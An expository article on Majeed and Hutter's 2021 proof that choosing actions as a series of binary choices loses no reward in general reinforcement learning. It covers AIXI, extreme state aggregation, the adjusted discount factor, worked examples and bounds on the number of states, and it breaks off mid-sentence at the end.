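# Majeed and Hutter's exact reduction of huge action spaces by action binarization

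## Agents that act on their whole history, and why many actions are a problem

Action binarization is a technique in the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn to collect reward. The agent picks an action by making a short series of yes-or-no choices, rather than choosing once among a great many actions. Ten such choices are enough for a thousand actions. In *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning*, Majeed and Hutter (2021) proved that the agent can achieve as much reward this way as if it chose directly, even if its environment's behavior depends on everything that has happened since the start. They used this result to greatly reduce an upper bound on the number of states such an agent has to tell apart.

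Sultan Majeed and his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, presented the paper at the 2021 AAAI conference, a large general meeting on artificial intelligence held online that February. Majeed was a student at the Australian National University, and Hutter was at both the university and Google DeepMind. The paper consists of definitions and proofs, with no experiments.

### Histories and values

Majeed and Hutter work in general reinforcement learning, where an agent and an environment take turns indefinitely. The environment sends an observation o (such as a camera image or a board position) and a numerical reward r. The agent responds with an action a, and the environment then sends a new observation o′ and reward r′. The history h is the record of the exchange so far, o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂…oₜrₜ. A policy specifies which action the agent takes after every possible history, or the probability that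 it takes each action. The environment also depends on the history: P(o′r′ | ha) is the probability that o′ and r′ come next after history h and action a. Majeed and Hutter assume that the sets of observations, rewards and actions are finite, but they assume almost nothing else about P.

An agent that runs forever could collect infinite total reward under both good and bad policies, so the theory discounts later rewards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full if it follows the next action, 0.9 if it comes one step later, and about 0.35 if it comes ten steps later. A reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − γ) = 10 in total, which is the most any policy can achieve if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

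Two quantities then describe what an agent could achieve. The optimal action value Q*(h, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a after history h and acting optimally from then on. The optimal value V*(h) is the largest Q*(h, a) over all actions. The Bellman optimality equation ties them together:

Q*(h, a) = Σ P(o′r′ | ha) · [ r′ + γ V*(hao′r′) ],  where V*(h) = maxₐ Q*(h, a)

The sum is over every possible next observation and reward, and hao′r′ is the history h followed by action a, observation o′ and reward r′. The value of an action is therefore its expected immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the history that follows. After each history, an optimal policy picks an action with the largest Q*.

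Suppose a box has two buttons, left and right, and a screen that is always blank. A press gives a reward of 1 if it differs from the previous press and 0 if it repeats it. The best policy is to alternate forever, which has a value of 10 at γ = 0.9. After any history that ends with a left press, Q*(h, right) = 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and Q*(h, left) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. After a right press, the two values are swapped. An agent that used only the current screen could not distinguish these histories. Its best policy is to choose either button with equal probability at every step, which gives a reward of 1 half the time and has a value of only 5.

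### Why no history ever repeats

Every step makes the history longer, so the agent never sees the same history twice. It therefore cannot estimate P in the usual way, by counting how often each outcome followed a given history. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, points out that the history on the right of the Bellman equation is always longer than the one on the left, so the equation never leads back to an earlier history. There are also too many histories to store a table of values in advance. Even the button box, with one observation, two rewards and two actions, allows 2 × 4¹⁹ (about 550 billion) distinct strings of observations, rewards and actions by its twentieth observation.

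Textbook reinforcement learning avoids these problems by assuming a Markov decision process (MDP), an environment whose next observation and reward depend only on the current state and action. In the simplest version, the state is the latest observation, so P(o′r′ | ha) = P(o′r′ | oa). With finitely many states, the Bellman equation becomes a finite system with one equation per state-action pair, which a computer can solve. Because states recur, an agent that does not know the probabilities can estimate them by counting how often each outcome follows each state-action pair.

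The button box is not an MDP over its screen, but it becomes one with two states if we treat the last press as the state. A box that gave a reward only on prime-numbered presses would need a state that counts the presses, and no finite set of states could represent that growing count. A common compromise is to assume that the environment is an MDP whose state is hidden from the agent. Majeed and Hutter grant that this covers almost every problem people care about, but the methods for solving such problems are very demanding, and there is no general guarantee that an agent can learn to behave optimally in them.

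### AIXI

The definitions of Q* and V* presuppose that somebody knows P. A general agent does not, and AIXI is Hutter's proposal for what it should do instead. He introduced it in 2000 and developed it at length in his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). As Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, explains it, decision theory already solves the problem for a known environment, and Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction solves prediction for an unknown one. AIXI joins the two by putting a mixture of all computable environments where the true one would stand in the Bellman equation. Write e for an observation and reward together. The mixture, ξ, and the agent are then

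ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ)

AIXI(h) = arg maxₐ Q*(h, a), with Q* calculated in ξ instead of P

The sum runs over all computable environments ν, and ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) is the probability that ν produces the observations and rewards e₁…eₜ if the agent takes the actions a₁…aₜ. K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The factor 2^(−K(ν)) is the weight of ν before any evidence, so each extra bit of program length halves the weight. The operator arg maxₐ returns the action with the largest Q*. Kim and Lee (2026) define AIXI the same way in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, as the optimal policy in the mixture environment.

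The agent learns by reweighting its hypotheses after each observation, so it needs no separate learning rule. Suppose one hypothesis treats each observation as a fair coin toss, while another, whose program is 20 bits longer, predicts each one with certainty. The simpler hypothesis starts with 2²⁰ (about a million) times the weight of the other. This ratio halves each time the longer hypothesis predicts correctly, so the two have equal weight after 20 correct predictions. If the longer hypothesis is wrong even once, its weight falls to zero. In principle, the agent needs no separate rule for exploration either, because an action that is likely to reveal which environment it is in raises the reward it can expect later, and Q* includes that gain.

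AIXI is optimal only on average. According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, but another agent may well do better in a particular environment. Kim and Lee cite a theorem from earlier work by Tor Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can be sure of ending up close to optimal in every environment. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure length, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recalls results by Hutter and others that with a badly chosen prior AIXI may never come to act optimally.

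AIXI is also impossible to compute. No algorithm can find the shortest program for an arbitrary environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can separate the programs that keep making predictions forever from those that eventually stop, so the mixture has to include both. ξ can still be approximated from below by running more programs for longer. But the agent needs the probability of the next observation given the past, which is a ratio of two such quantities, and a ratio of two underestimates may be too high or too low. The agent must also compare expected values that may be exactly equal, and a finite amount of computation may never settle a tie. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *new intro textbook on aixi* gives these last two reasons, and adds that a good approximation is computable in the limit.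 Hutter also built a bounded version, AIXItl, which is at least as good as any other agent limited to time t and program length l, but its computation time is on the order of t · 2^l, which is too long to be practical.

### From an ideal agent to one with few states

Much of the later work aims to let the agent act on something smaller than its full history. In *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, Hutter (2009) proposed that an agent should search for a map from histories to a modest number of states that behave like an MDP. He called the approach "a scaled-down practical instantiation of AIXI". A suitable map is often easy to find by hand. In chess against an opponent who never changes strategy, the current board is enough, and in classical physics, the positions of objects at two successive moments are enough. When nobody knows a good map in advance, the agent searches for the one with the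 best score. Hutter's score rates each map by how briefly the sequence of states and rewards it produces can be encoded.

Hutter's 2014 paper dropped the requirement that the states form an MDP. Extreme state aggregation, a method from that paper, merges histories whenever their optimal action values are nearly equal, even if different observations follow them. Treating the merged states as Markov and solving the resulting MDP still gives a nearly optimal policy for the original problem. The number of merged states has an upper bound that holds for every environment, however complicated.

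Majeed took up this line of work in his doctoral thesis, *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021). He names four hurdles between the theory and a practical general agent: the agent must scale with its resources, we must be able to specify what we want from it, it must withstand small disturbances, and we must be able to monitor and control it. He works only on the first and sets the others aside by assuming that the reward captures the intended goal and that agent and environment affect each other only through a fixed channel. He thinks the assumption about reward is not very hard to satisfy in most domains, but grants that a realistic scenario would require a proper treatment of monitoring and control. He claims that abstraction, the mapping of histories (and sometimes actions) to a compact set, is "a pathway to a scalable artificial general intelligence". The more memory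 a machine had, the finer the map it would use. Most of the thesis is about which maps come with a guarantee on performance. Chapter 9 is adapted from the binarization paper.

Research in the wider programme is still active. The textbook by Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024), *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, covers two decades of progress. It describes approximations that replace the mixture over all programs with an efficient mixture over a limited class of predictors, and replace exact planning with random sampling of possible futures. An agent of this type has learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a version of Pacman by trial and error, without being given the rules. Since then, Wyeth and Hutter have extended AIXI from rewards to a wider class of goals, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the theory to agents that are part of their environment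 and share it with others like themselves. Kim and Lee describe the first agent proven near-optimal in this general setting that predicts its own future reward directly, without a model of its environment. The proof requires that the agent's hypotheses include the truth about the returns its own behaviour will bring. Genewein and colleagues judge that practical, scalable algorithms remain elusive and that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

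### When there are many actions

In both of his papers on reducing histories to states, Hutter assumed a small set of actions and noted that this was restrictive. He took the set to be "finite and small" in 2009 and "finite and smallish" in 2014.

Many problems involve a large number of possible actions. A Go player on a full-size board can choose from up to 361 points or pass. A robot arm with seven joints and ten settings for each has ten million possible commands. If an action is a word of up to ten letters, the alphabet and a blank for padding give 27¹⁰ strings, or about 200 trillion. Most are nonsense, but the agent does not know that at the start. An agent that rates its options one by one, as Kim and Lee's does at every step, must rate all of them before it can act.

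Having many actions is a much bigger problem for extreme state aggregation. Two histories may share a state only if their optimal values nearly agree for every action, so each additional action is another way for them to differ. The limit on the number of states does not depend on how complicated the environment is, but, as Majeed and Hutter stress, it grows exponentially with the number of actions. Each action multiplies the limit by the same large factor, and Go has 362 actions.

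## Replacing one action by a series of binary choices

Majeed and Hutter's reduction gives every action a code of d bits, and the agent chooses the code one bit at a time. Nine bits are enough for the 362 actions in Go, since 2⁹ = 512. The agent then compares only two options at a time, but it makes nine choices for every move.

Majeed and Hutter call the general technique sequentialization, and it works with any finite set of symbols. Some actions are already strings of symbols. A command to the robot arm has seven, one for each joint, and a padded word is a string of letters. Binarization is sequentialization with two symbols, which makes each choice as small as possible. Each of the arm's ten million commands then needs 24 bits, and each of the 200 trillion ten-letter strings needs 48.

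### The code and the buffer

An encoder C turns each action into a string of d bits, and a decoder D turns the string back into the action. Every action needs its own code and every code must stand for an action, so the number of actions has to be a power of two. If it is not, we can add copies of existing actions. Majeed and Hutter give an example with five actions, a₁ to a₅. Three bits make eight codes, so they add three copies of a₅, each with its own label. All four versions of a₅ do the same thing in the environment, so the copies do not change what the agent can achieve.

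A buffer that stores the code sits between the agent and the environment. Suppose the latest observation is o and the agent chooses action a, whose code is x₁x₂…x_d.

1. The agent sends x₁. The buffer stores the bit and returns the old observation o with a reward of 0.
2. The same happens with each further bit up to the second-last.
3. The agent sends x_d. The buffer decodes the whole string into a and passes it to the environment, which responds with a new observation o′ and reward r′. The buffer hands both to the agent.

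The buffer and the original environment together form the binarized environment. It receives single bits as actions and returns observations and rewards with probabilities that depend on the history, so it fits the general definition of an environment. Following Majeed and Hutter, we write P̆ for its probabilities and Q̆* and V̆* for its optimal values. While a code is incomplete, the dummy response has probability 1 under P̆. After the last bit is received, each pair of o′ and r′ has its original probability P(o′r′ | ha). Implementing the buffer does not require knowing P.

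The repeated observation is a placeholder, and any fixed observation would work. The dummy reward could also be a nonzero constant, which would shift the value of every policy by the same amount after any completed action, but zero keeps the algebra simple.

The agent's record of events now looks different. A function g translates each original history into its binarized version, one action at a time:

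g(hao′r′) = g(h) x₁ o r⊥ x₂ o r⊥ … x_d o′r′

Here o is the last observation in h, and r⊥ is the dummy reward of 0. The first observation and reward stay as they are. If an agent sees o₁r₁, takes an action a₁ with code 10 and then sees o₂r₂, the original history is o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂. The binarized history is o₁r₁ **1** o₁r⊥ **0** o₂r₂, with the agent's bits in bold.

Different original histories always have different binarized versions, so the translation loses no information. Some binarized histories have no original counterpart because they stop partway through a code. The agent can track its position in a code by counting bits. It doesn't need a list of the original actions, or even to be told that they exist.

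### Why the discount factor has to change

The binarized environment takes d steps for every step of the original, so using the same discount factor would make the agent too impatient. Suppose γ = 0.81 and d = 2, and the agent can choose between a reward of 0.7 now and a reward of 1 after one step of the original environment. The later reward is worth 0.81, so the agent should wait. But if the discount is applied at every binary step, the later reward is worth only 0.81² ≈ 0.656, and the agent takes the smaller reward instead.

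The error grows with the length of the code. With γ = 0.9 and ten-bit codes, discounting every bit by γ would reduce the weight of the next reward from 0.9 to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The agent would then choose optimally for a discount factor of about 0.35, which can require a very different policy from the one that is optimal for 0.9.

Majeed and Hutter therefore give the binarized problem its own discount factor, λ, and require that d bits together discount by exactly γ:

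λ^d = γ, so λ = γ^(1/d)

In the example, λ = √0.81 = 0.9. A full step again multiplies rewards by 0.9² = 0.81, so the agent waits. Both rewards are also multiplied by 0.9 because the agent has to enter two bits before anything happens, but this does not change the choice.

*Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition* (Wen, Wan and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same error in language-model agents, whose actions are strings of tokens (words or parts of words). It shows that discounting every token by the ordinary factor γ creates a different decision problem, and that the discrepancy grows with the number of tokens in an action. Wen, Wan and colleagues solve this by applying no discount within an action and the full γ after its last token, which also restores the right choice in the example above. Majeed and Hutter instead spread the discount evenly over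 the bits, so their binarized problem has a single discount factor below 1. Theorems about ordinary discounted problems therefore apply to it directly, including the one they later use to count states.

Spreading the discount this way works only if all codes have the same length. In *MARFT*, a framework for training teams of language models, Liao, Wen and colleagues (2025) show that when each token within an action has its own discount, the total discount depends on how many tokens the actions contain. With λ = 0.9, a reward that follows a one-bit code would keep its full weight, while the same reward after a three-bit code would be multiplied by 0.81. The agent would therefore favour some actions merely because their codes were short. Padding the action set to a power of two avoids this.

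### Why the two problems have the same solution

The proof compares the optimal values of the two problems, starting with the last bit of a code. Let f(h, a) be the optimal value of sending the last bit of a's code after history h, when the buffer already holds the other bits. The environment responds to this bit, so

f(h, a) = Σ P(o′r′ | ha) · [ r′ + λ V̆*(g(hao′r′)) ]

The agent then has to enter another d bits. The first d − 1 of them earn nothing and have a certain outcome, and each multiplies the value of what follows by λ. The best the agent can do is enter the code whose last bit has the highest value:

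V̆*(g(hao′r′)) = λ^(d−1) · max over a′ of f(hao′r′, a′)

If we put this into the first equation, the powers of λ combine into λ · λ^(d−1) = λ^d = γ:

f(h, a) = Σ P(o′r′ | ha) · [ r′ + γ · max over a′ of f(hao′r′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman optimality equation of the original problem, with f in place of Q*. It has only one bounded solution. If the largest difference between two bounded solutions were M, the equation would imply that M is at most γM, and since γ is less than 1, M must be zero. Therefore f(h, a) = Q*(h, a), so the last bit of an action's code has the same value as the action in the original problem.

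The values of the earlier bits follow from this. Once the agent has sent the bits x₁…xᵢ, it can still reach the actions whose codes begin with those bits. Another d − i bits separate it from the end of the code, and again they earn nothing until the last one takes effect. The optimal value of bit i is therefore

λ^(d−i) · max of Q*(h, a) over all actions a whose codes begin with x₁…xᵢ

At any point in the code, the values of both options are multiplied by the same factor λ^(d−i), so the factor does not affect which is better. An agent that always chooses the bit with the higher value never rules out the best action and ends up taking it.

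Majeed and Hutter also need to know how well an imperfect policy performs. Any policy for the binarized problem induces a policy for the original one, in which the probability of an action is the product of the probabilities of its bits. If a policy chooses 0 as the first bit with probability 0.8 and then 0 as the second with probability 0.9, it takes the action with code 00 with probability 0.72.

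The two policies produce the same rewards in a different rhythm. The original policy receives its rewards with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on. The binarized policy receives d − 1 zeros before each reward, so the weights are λ^(d−1), λ^(2d−1), λ^(3d−1) and so on. Since λ^d = γ, these equal λ^(d−1) times 1, γ, γ² and so on. The value of any binarized policy after a completed action is therefore λ^(d−1) times the value of the policy it induces. The optimal values have the same ratio, so any shortfall from the optimum has it as well:

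V*(h) − (value of the induced policy) = [ V̆*(g(h)) − (value of the binarized policy) ] / λ^(d−1)

Majeed and Hutter prove that sequentialization preserves near-optimality. If the binarized policy is within λ^(d−1)ε of optimal, the policy it induces in the original problem is within ε of optimal. With ε = 0, an optimal binarized policy induces an optimal original policy, which is why they call the reduction exact.

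The tolerance is only slightly stricter when γ is close to 1. The factor λ^(d−1) equals γ^((d−1)/d), which is greater than γ for any code length. With γ = 0.9, an agent that must be within 0.1 of the optimum never needs a tolerance below 0.09. The main drawback is that the agent has to look more steps ahead. With ten-bit codes and γ = 0.9, λ is about 0.9895, and a reward ten actions away is a hundred binary choices away.

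### An example with four actions

Consider a problem with a single state, in which the agent chooses among the same four actions at every step. Their codes are 00, 01, 10 and 11, and their rewards are 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.8, respectively. Let γ = 0.81, so that λ = 0.9.

The best policy is to take action 00 every time, and its value is 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.263. The optimal value of each action is its immediate reward plus 0.81 × 5.263 = 4.263, because the agent can take action 00 at every later step.

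| Code | Reward | Q*, also the value of the last bit |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 5.263 |
| 01 | 0 | 4.263 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 4.763 |
| 11 | 0.8 | 5.063 |

If the first bit is 0, actions 00 and 01 remain available. The better one is worth 5.263, so the bit is worth 0.9 × 5.263 = 4.737. If the first bit is 1, actions 10 and 11 remain, and the better one is worth 5.063, so the bit is worth 0.9 × 5.063 = 4.557. The agent therefore sends 0. It then compares the values of 00 and 01, which are 5.263 and 4.263, and sends 0 again, which selects the best action, 00.

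We can check these numbers without the theorem. An agent that keeps entering 00 in the binarized problem receives the rewards 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. At λ = 0.9, their discounted sum is 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.81) = 4.737, the value we found for the first bit.

An agent that always enters 11 does worse, with a value of 0.8/0.19 = 4.211 in the original problem and 3.789 in the binarized one. The shortfalls are 1.053 and 0.947, and the second is 0.9 times the first.

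### Environments that are already MDPs

The proof doesn't require the original environment to be an MDP. But if it is one, the plain buffer breaks the Markov property, so the latest observation is no longer enough to predict what comes next. In the four-action example, the agent always sees the same observation, but the reward for sending a 0 is 0 at the start of a code, 1 if the code's first bit was 0, and 0.5 if it was 1.

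Majeed and Hutter restore the Markov property by changing the dummy observation. After i bits, the buffer returns the old observation together with the bits so far, (o, x₁, …, xᵢ). While the code is incomplete, the next observation is the current one with the new bit added. When the last bit arrives, it and the current observation determine the action, and o and the action determine the probabilities of the next observation and reward in the original MDP. At every step, the next observation and reward therefore depend only on the current observation and bit, so the binarized environment is an MDP over the longer observations. Majeed and Hutter credit András György with pointing out that a simple version of the scheme has this property.

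The price is a larger number of states. Each original observation now appears with no bits, one bit, and so on up to d − 1 bits. With |O| observations and |A| actions (after padding), the total is

|O| · (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(d−1)) = |O| · (2^d − 1) = |O| · (|A| − 1)

With four actions, binarization triples the number of states. In Go, each board position would become 511 states. An agent that stores a value for every state and action would need 2|O|(|A| − 1) entries instead of |O||A|, or almost twice as many. In this form, binarization mostly replaces a large action space with a large state space. Majeed and Hutter avoid that growth with extreme state aggregation.

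### Assumptions and the choice of code

The theorem covers every environment with finite sets of observations, rewards and actions, an interaction that never ends, and a constant discount factor. Majeed and Hutter leave out cases in which the agent or the environment can stop responding, because these would complicate the model. The discount factor must be constant because a single λ can reproduce the original weights only if every original step discounts by the same amount. The proof also needs γ to be greater than 0, although their general definition allows γ = 0. If γ were 0, λ would also be 0, and with codes of two or more bits, the agent would have no reason to prefer either value of the first bit.

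The construction also assumes that the environment does not change while the agent enters a code. This is harmless if the bits are steps in the agent's internal decision. But if entering each bit took real time and the environment changed in the meantime, the binarized problem would no longer match the original.

Continuous actions must be rounded to a finite set before they can be binarized. A throttle setting between 0 and 1 becomes a ten-bit code if 1,024 levels are fine enough, and each further bit doubles the precision. In a follow-up paper, *Reducing Planning Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Abstractions*, Majeed and Hutter (2021) write that a sufficiently fine grid almost always works without adverse effects. That is a judgement about typical problems. The theorem establishes exact equivalence only for the rounded problem and does not cover any loss from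 rounding.

The theorem holds for any assignment of codes to actions, but some assignments may make learning easier. Majeed and Hutter mention a game controller on which one bit could mean left or right and another up or down. They also suggest that a clever code might assign strings with few non-zero symbols to the best actions, which could make those actions easier to learn.

In the four-action example, the choice of code could mislead an agent that does not yet know the rewards. Suppose the agent picks its second bit at random. Its average reward is then 0.5 after a first bit of 0 and 0.65 after a first bit of 1, so its early experience would lead it to prefer 1, even though the best action starts with 0. If we swap the codes 01 and 11, the two best actions both start with 0, and the averages become 0.9 for 0 and 0.25 for 1. The swap also increases the gap between the optimal values of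 the two first bits from 0.18 to 0.45.

Padding can distort early experience too. With five actions and three extra copies of a₅, an agent that sends random bits takes a₅ half of the time and each of the other actions one time in eight.

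## How binary choices reduce the number of states

Binarization is most useful together with Hutter's extreme state aggregation (ESA), because ESA's upper bound on the number of states grows exponentially with the number of actions, and binarization leaves only two actions. It also moves the discount factor closer to 1 and requires the agent to distinguish values more finely, but this adds far fewer states than the smaller action set removes.

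### Merging histories by value

ESA starts with a grid of some width w. For each history h, we take the optimal value of every action, divide it by w and round down:

φ(h) = ( ⌊Q*(h, a)/w⌋ for every action a )

Histories with the same list of whole numbers share a state. With two actions and w = 0.5, a history with values 9.7 and 8.2 and a history with values 9.9 and 8.4 both get the list (19, 16). A history with values 9.7 and 8.6 gets (19, 17) and belongs to a different state.

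Observations matter only through these values. Majeed and Hutter give the example of an agent that switches to higher-resolution images. A map whose states must predict the next image then needs more states, even if the extra detail doesn't affect reward, while the limit for ESA stays the same.

The merged states usually do not form an MDP, because two histories in the same state can lead to different futures. Hutter's solution is to average over them. The result is a surrogate MDP, with transition probabilities

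p(s′r′ | sa) = Σ B(h | sa) · P(s′r′ | ha)

The sum runs over the histories h in state s, and P(s′r′ | ha) is the probability that action a leads from h to a history in state s′ with reward r′. The weights B(h | sa) are any non-negative numbers that add up to 1 for each state and action. Standard methods can find the best action for each state of this finite MDP. The agent then takes that action after every history in the state.

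In one of Hutter's examples, the merged process is far from Markov, but the surrogate's values are still exactly right. The environment has four observations, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the agent's actions have no effect. The map keeps only the second digit, so 00 and 10 become state 0, while 01 and 11 become state 1. The environment stays in state 0 half the time from 00 but always moves to state 1 from 10, so the next state depends on the first digit, which the map discards.

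The values do not depend on that digit. At γ = 0.9, state 0 has a value of 4.737 and state 1 has a value of 5.263. Observation 10 has a higher expected future value than 00, but 00 comes with a reward of 0.237 and 10 with none, which exactly offsets the difference. If the surrogate weights the two observations equally, state 0 has an average reward of 0.118 and a one-in-four chance of staying in state 0. Its value is then 0.118 + 0.9 × (0.25 × 4.737 + 0.75 × 5.263) = 4.737. Any other weights give the same value.

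### How much the rounding costs

Let δ be the largest difference between the surrogate's optimal action values and the true ones. The surrogate's value for an action is an average reward plus γ times the value of the next state, so errors in later values contribute at most γδ. Merging contributes at most w more, because the histories in a state have values within w of each other. Therefore δ ≤ γδ + w, so δ ≤ w/(1 − γ).

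An agent that relies on the surrogate may overrate one action by δ and underrate the best one by δ, so a single choice costs at most 2w/(1 − γ). It may make such a mistake at every step, which multiplies the possible loss by 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Hutter's error bound follows:

V*(h) − (value of the agent's policy) ≤ 2w/(1 − γ)²

At γ = 0.9, the loss can be 200 times the grid width. To be within ε = 0.1 of the optimum, the agent needs a grid of width 0.0005.

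The number of states follows from the width. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, action values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and the grid divides this range into 1/(w(1 − γ)) cells. Setting w = ε(1 − γ)²/2 guarantees a final gap of at most ε and gives 2/(ε(1 − γ)³) cells. Each state specifies one cell for every action, so

number of states ≤ ( 2 / (ε(1 − γ)³) )^|A|

Hutter's original formula has a 3 where Majeed and Hutter's has a 2, because they drop an unnecessary grid point at zero. They know of no other method with such a universal limit. But with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, there are 20,000 cells per action, so 1,024 actions give a limit of 20,000¹⁰²⁴, or about 10⁴⁴⁰⁴, states.

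### The bound for binary choices

The map ψ takes a binarized history, which may stop partway through a code, and records two rounded values, one for sending 0 and one for sending 1. Histories at different points in a code can share a state if they match on both values, so ESA does not need a separate state for every partial code.

Majeed and Hutter derive the new limit by making three changes to the old one. The number of actions becomes 2, the discount factor becomes λ, and the tolerance becomes ε′ = λ^(d−1)ε:

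number of states ≤ ( 2 / (ε′(1 − λ)³) )²

It remains to express this in terms of γ and d. Since λ^d = γ, we can write 1 − γ as (1 − λ)(1 + λ + … + λ^(d−1)). The second bracket has d terms, none greater than 1, so 1 − λ is at least (1 − γ)/d. Majeed and Hutter use the slightly weaker estimate (1 − γ)/(d + 1 − γ). As ε′ is also at least γε, the limit becomes

number of states ≤ 4(d + 1 − γ)⁶ / ( γ²ε²(1 − γ)⁶ )

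For 1,024 actions, d is 10, and the same γ and ε as before give about 5 × 10¹⁴ states. The grid has to be about a hundred times finer than in the original problem, and each value has about 19 million cells instead of 20,000. But each state combines only two values instead of 1,024.

The paper's abstract describes this limit as logarithmic in the number of actions. More precisely, it grows with the sixth power of the logarithm, since d is log₂|A| rounded up. Increasing the number of actions from a thousand to a million doubles d and multiplies the limit by about 62.

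A simple refinement, not in the paper, lowers the power from six to four. The general formula allows values up to 1/(1 − λ), about 95 here. But the agent can earn a reward only when it completes a code, so no value exceeds 1/(1 − γ) = 10. Counting only the cells below 10 reduces the limit to about 5 × 10¹².

These are upper limits for the worst possible environment, and a particular problem may need far fewer states. Majeed and Hutter warn that the limit is still huge for any reasonable γ and ε. They suggest testing the method on a problem where ordinary ESA needs more states than the binarized version. They do not provide such a problem, but it is easy to construct one by hand.

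### An example with 1,024 actions

Suppose each observation is a random number from 0 to 1,023, and the agent has 1,024 actions numbered the same way. The action that matches the observation earns 1 and all others earn 0. The agent's choice doesn't affect later observations. At γ = 0.9, the matching action is worth 10 and every other action is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

Without binarization, each observation's list of values has a 10 in a different place and 9 everywhere else, so merging only histories with exactly equal values leaves 1,024 states.

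Now suppose each action's code is its number in binary, so the agent has to copy the observation bit by bit. Before the first bit, there are two cases, since either 0 or 1 is right. Before each of the other nine bits, there is also a third case, in which the agent has already made a mistake and both options are equally bad. The optimal values depend only on the position in the code and the case, so there are 2 + 9 × 3 = 29 states.

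This small number of states is enough because the agent moves to a new state after every bit. Each state determines only one right bit, but an agent that makes no mistakes passes through ten states in a row, and their ten right bits together identify the right action. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of ten bits, one for each action.

Having fewer states requires more computation in the map ψ. To decide which of the 29 states applies, ψ must read the whole observation, compare it with the bits sent so far and look up the next bit. The agent's table of states is smaller, but the information it used to hold is now in the map. The bounds limit the number of states but not the complexity of the map.

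### Are the binary choices necessary?

Majeed and Hutter suggest that a logarithmic limit should be possible without binarization. They propose constructing the small map ψ for the binarized problem and then applying it to the original histories. This would produce an equally small map φ, which the agent could use without sending any bits.

In the 1,024-action example, original histories correspond to binarized histories at the start of a code, where ψ has only two states. These states indicate only whether the right action's number begins with 0 or 1, so an agent that had to choose all ten bits at once would have to guess the other nine.

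No other map with fewer than 1,024 states can avoid the problem if the agent chooses its action from the state alone. This follows from an elementary argument that is in neither of Majeed and Hutter's papers. At least two of the possible first observations must share a state, so the agent chooses each action with the same probability after both. The probabilities of the two matching actions add up to at most 1, so one of them is at most 1/2. After that action's observation, the agent immediately loses at least 1/2 in expected reward. It cannot make up the loss later, because an optimal agent already earns 1 at every step.

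The same argument works for any number of actions. An agent that uses its state to choose a whole action at once may therefore need at least |A| states to be within ε of the optimum, for any ε below 1/2. Since |A| eventually exceeds any fixed power of log |A|, no universal limit of the kind Majeed and Hutter hope for can hold for such agents. The suggestion could still work if the agent consulted several states in turn before acting, but it would then be making a series of smaller choices again.

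### Recording less about each history

Without binarization, the argument rules out a limit on the number of states that is logarithmic in the number of actions |A|, but not a linear one. Hutter had already looked for a linear limit in 2014. He considered recording only the rounded optimal value V*(h) and the best action, instead of the rounded value of every action. The number of states would then be proportional to |A|.

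Hutter knew that merging observations with the same best action can lead to the wrong policy. In one of his examples, an environment has two observations and the agent has two actions, α and β. Action α earns 1/6 after observation 0 and 1 after observation 1, while β earns 0 and 1/2. At low discount factors, α is therefore best after both. But α always leads to observation 0, and β leads to each observation half of the time. If the map merges the two observations, an agent that always takes α averages a reward of 1/6, while one that always takes β averages 1/4. In a surrogate MDP with these averages, β is the optimal action, although α is better in the original environment.

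Hutter proved that the surrogate gives the right policy if merged histories have exactly the same optimal value and the same best action. He left open whether this still holds when the values differ slightly. Jan Leike soon showed that it does not with a counterexample, which Majeed and Hutter cite from the journal version of Hutter's paper, *Extreme state aggregation beyond Markov decision processes* (2016).

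The merge can fail even in a simple case. Suppose observations x and y appear at random, whatever the agent does. After x, action α earns 0.51 and β earns 0.505. After y, α earns 0.50 and β earns nothing. Action α is best after both observations, and the optimal values differ by only 0.01, so the map merges them. Suppose also that the agent has tried α only after y and β only after x. In its surrogate MDP, α is worth 0.50 and β is worth 0.505, so the agent chooses β and loses 0.50 whenever y appears. Ordinary ESA with a fine grid would have kept x and y separate, because the values of β differ so much between them.

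The fix is to record more about the actions, but less than a rounded value for each. In his thesis of August 2021, Majeed proposed that a state should also specify which actions are nearly optimal. In the example, both actions are nearly optimal after x but only α is after y, so the two observations no longer share a state. At that point, he could only conjecture that this always works, but he had found no counterexample in tests on randomly generated MDPs.

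Majeed and Hutter proved it that December. In every history grouped into a state, any action outside the recorded set of nearly optimal actions is clearly worse than the best action, so no weighted average over those histories can make it look best. The surrogate may still pick the wrong action, but only one that is nearly as good. The recorded set can be any subset of the actions that includes the best one. There are |A| possible best actions and 2^(|A|−1) ways to choose the rest of the set, so the limit on the number of states is of order |A| · 2^|A|. This is still exponential in the number of actions, but each extra action now roughly doubles the limit instead of multiplying it by 20,000.

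Binarization again removes the exponential growth. With two options, there are two possible best bits, and the other bit either is or is not nearly optimal. That makes four combinations for each rounded value of V̆*. Since a state now contains one rounded value instead of two, the power of the logarithm falls from six to three:

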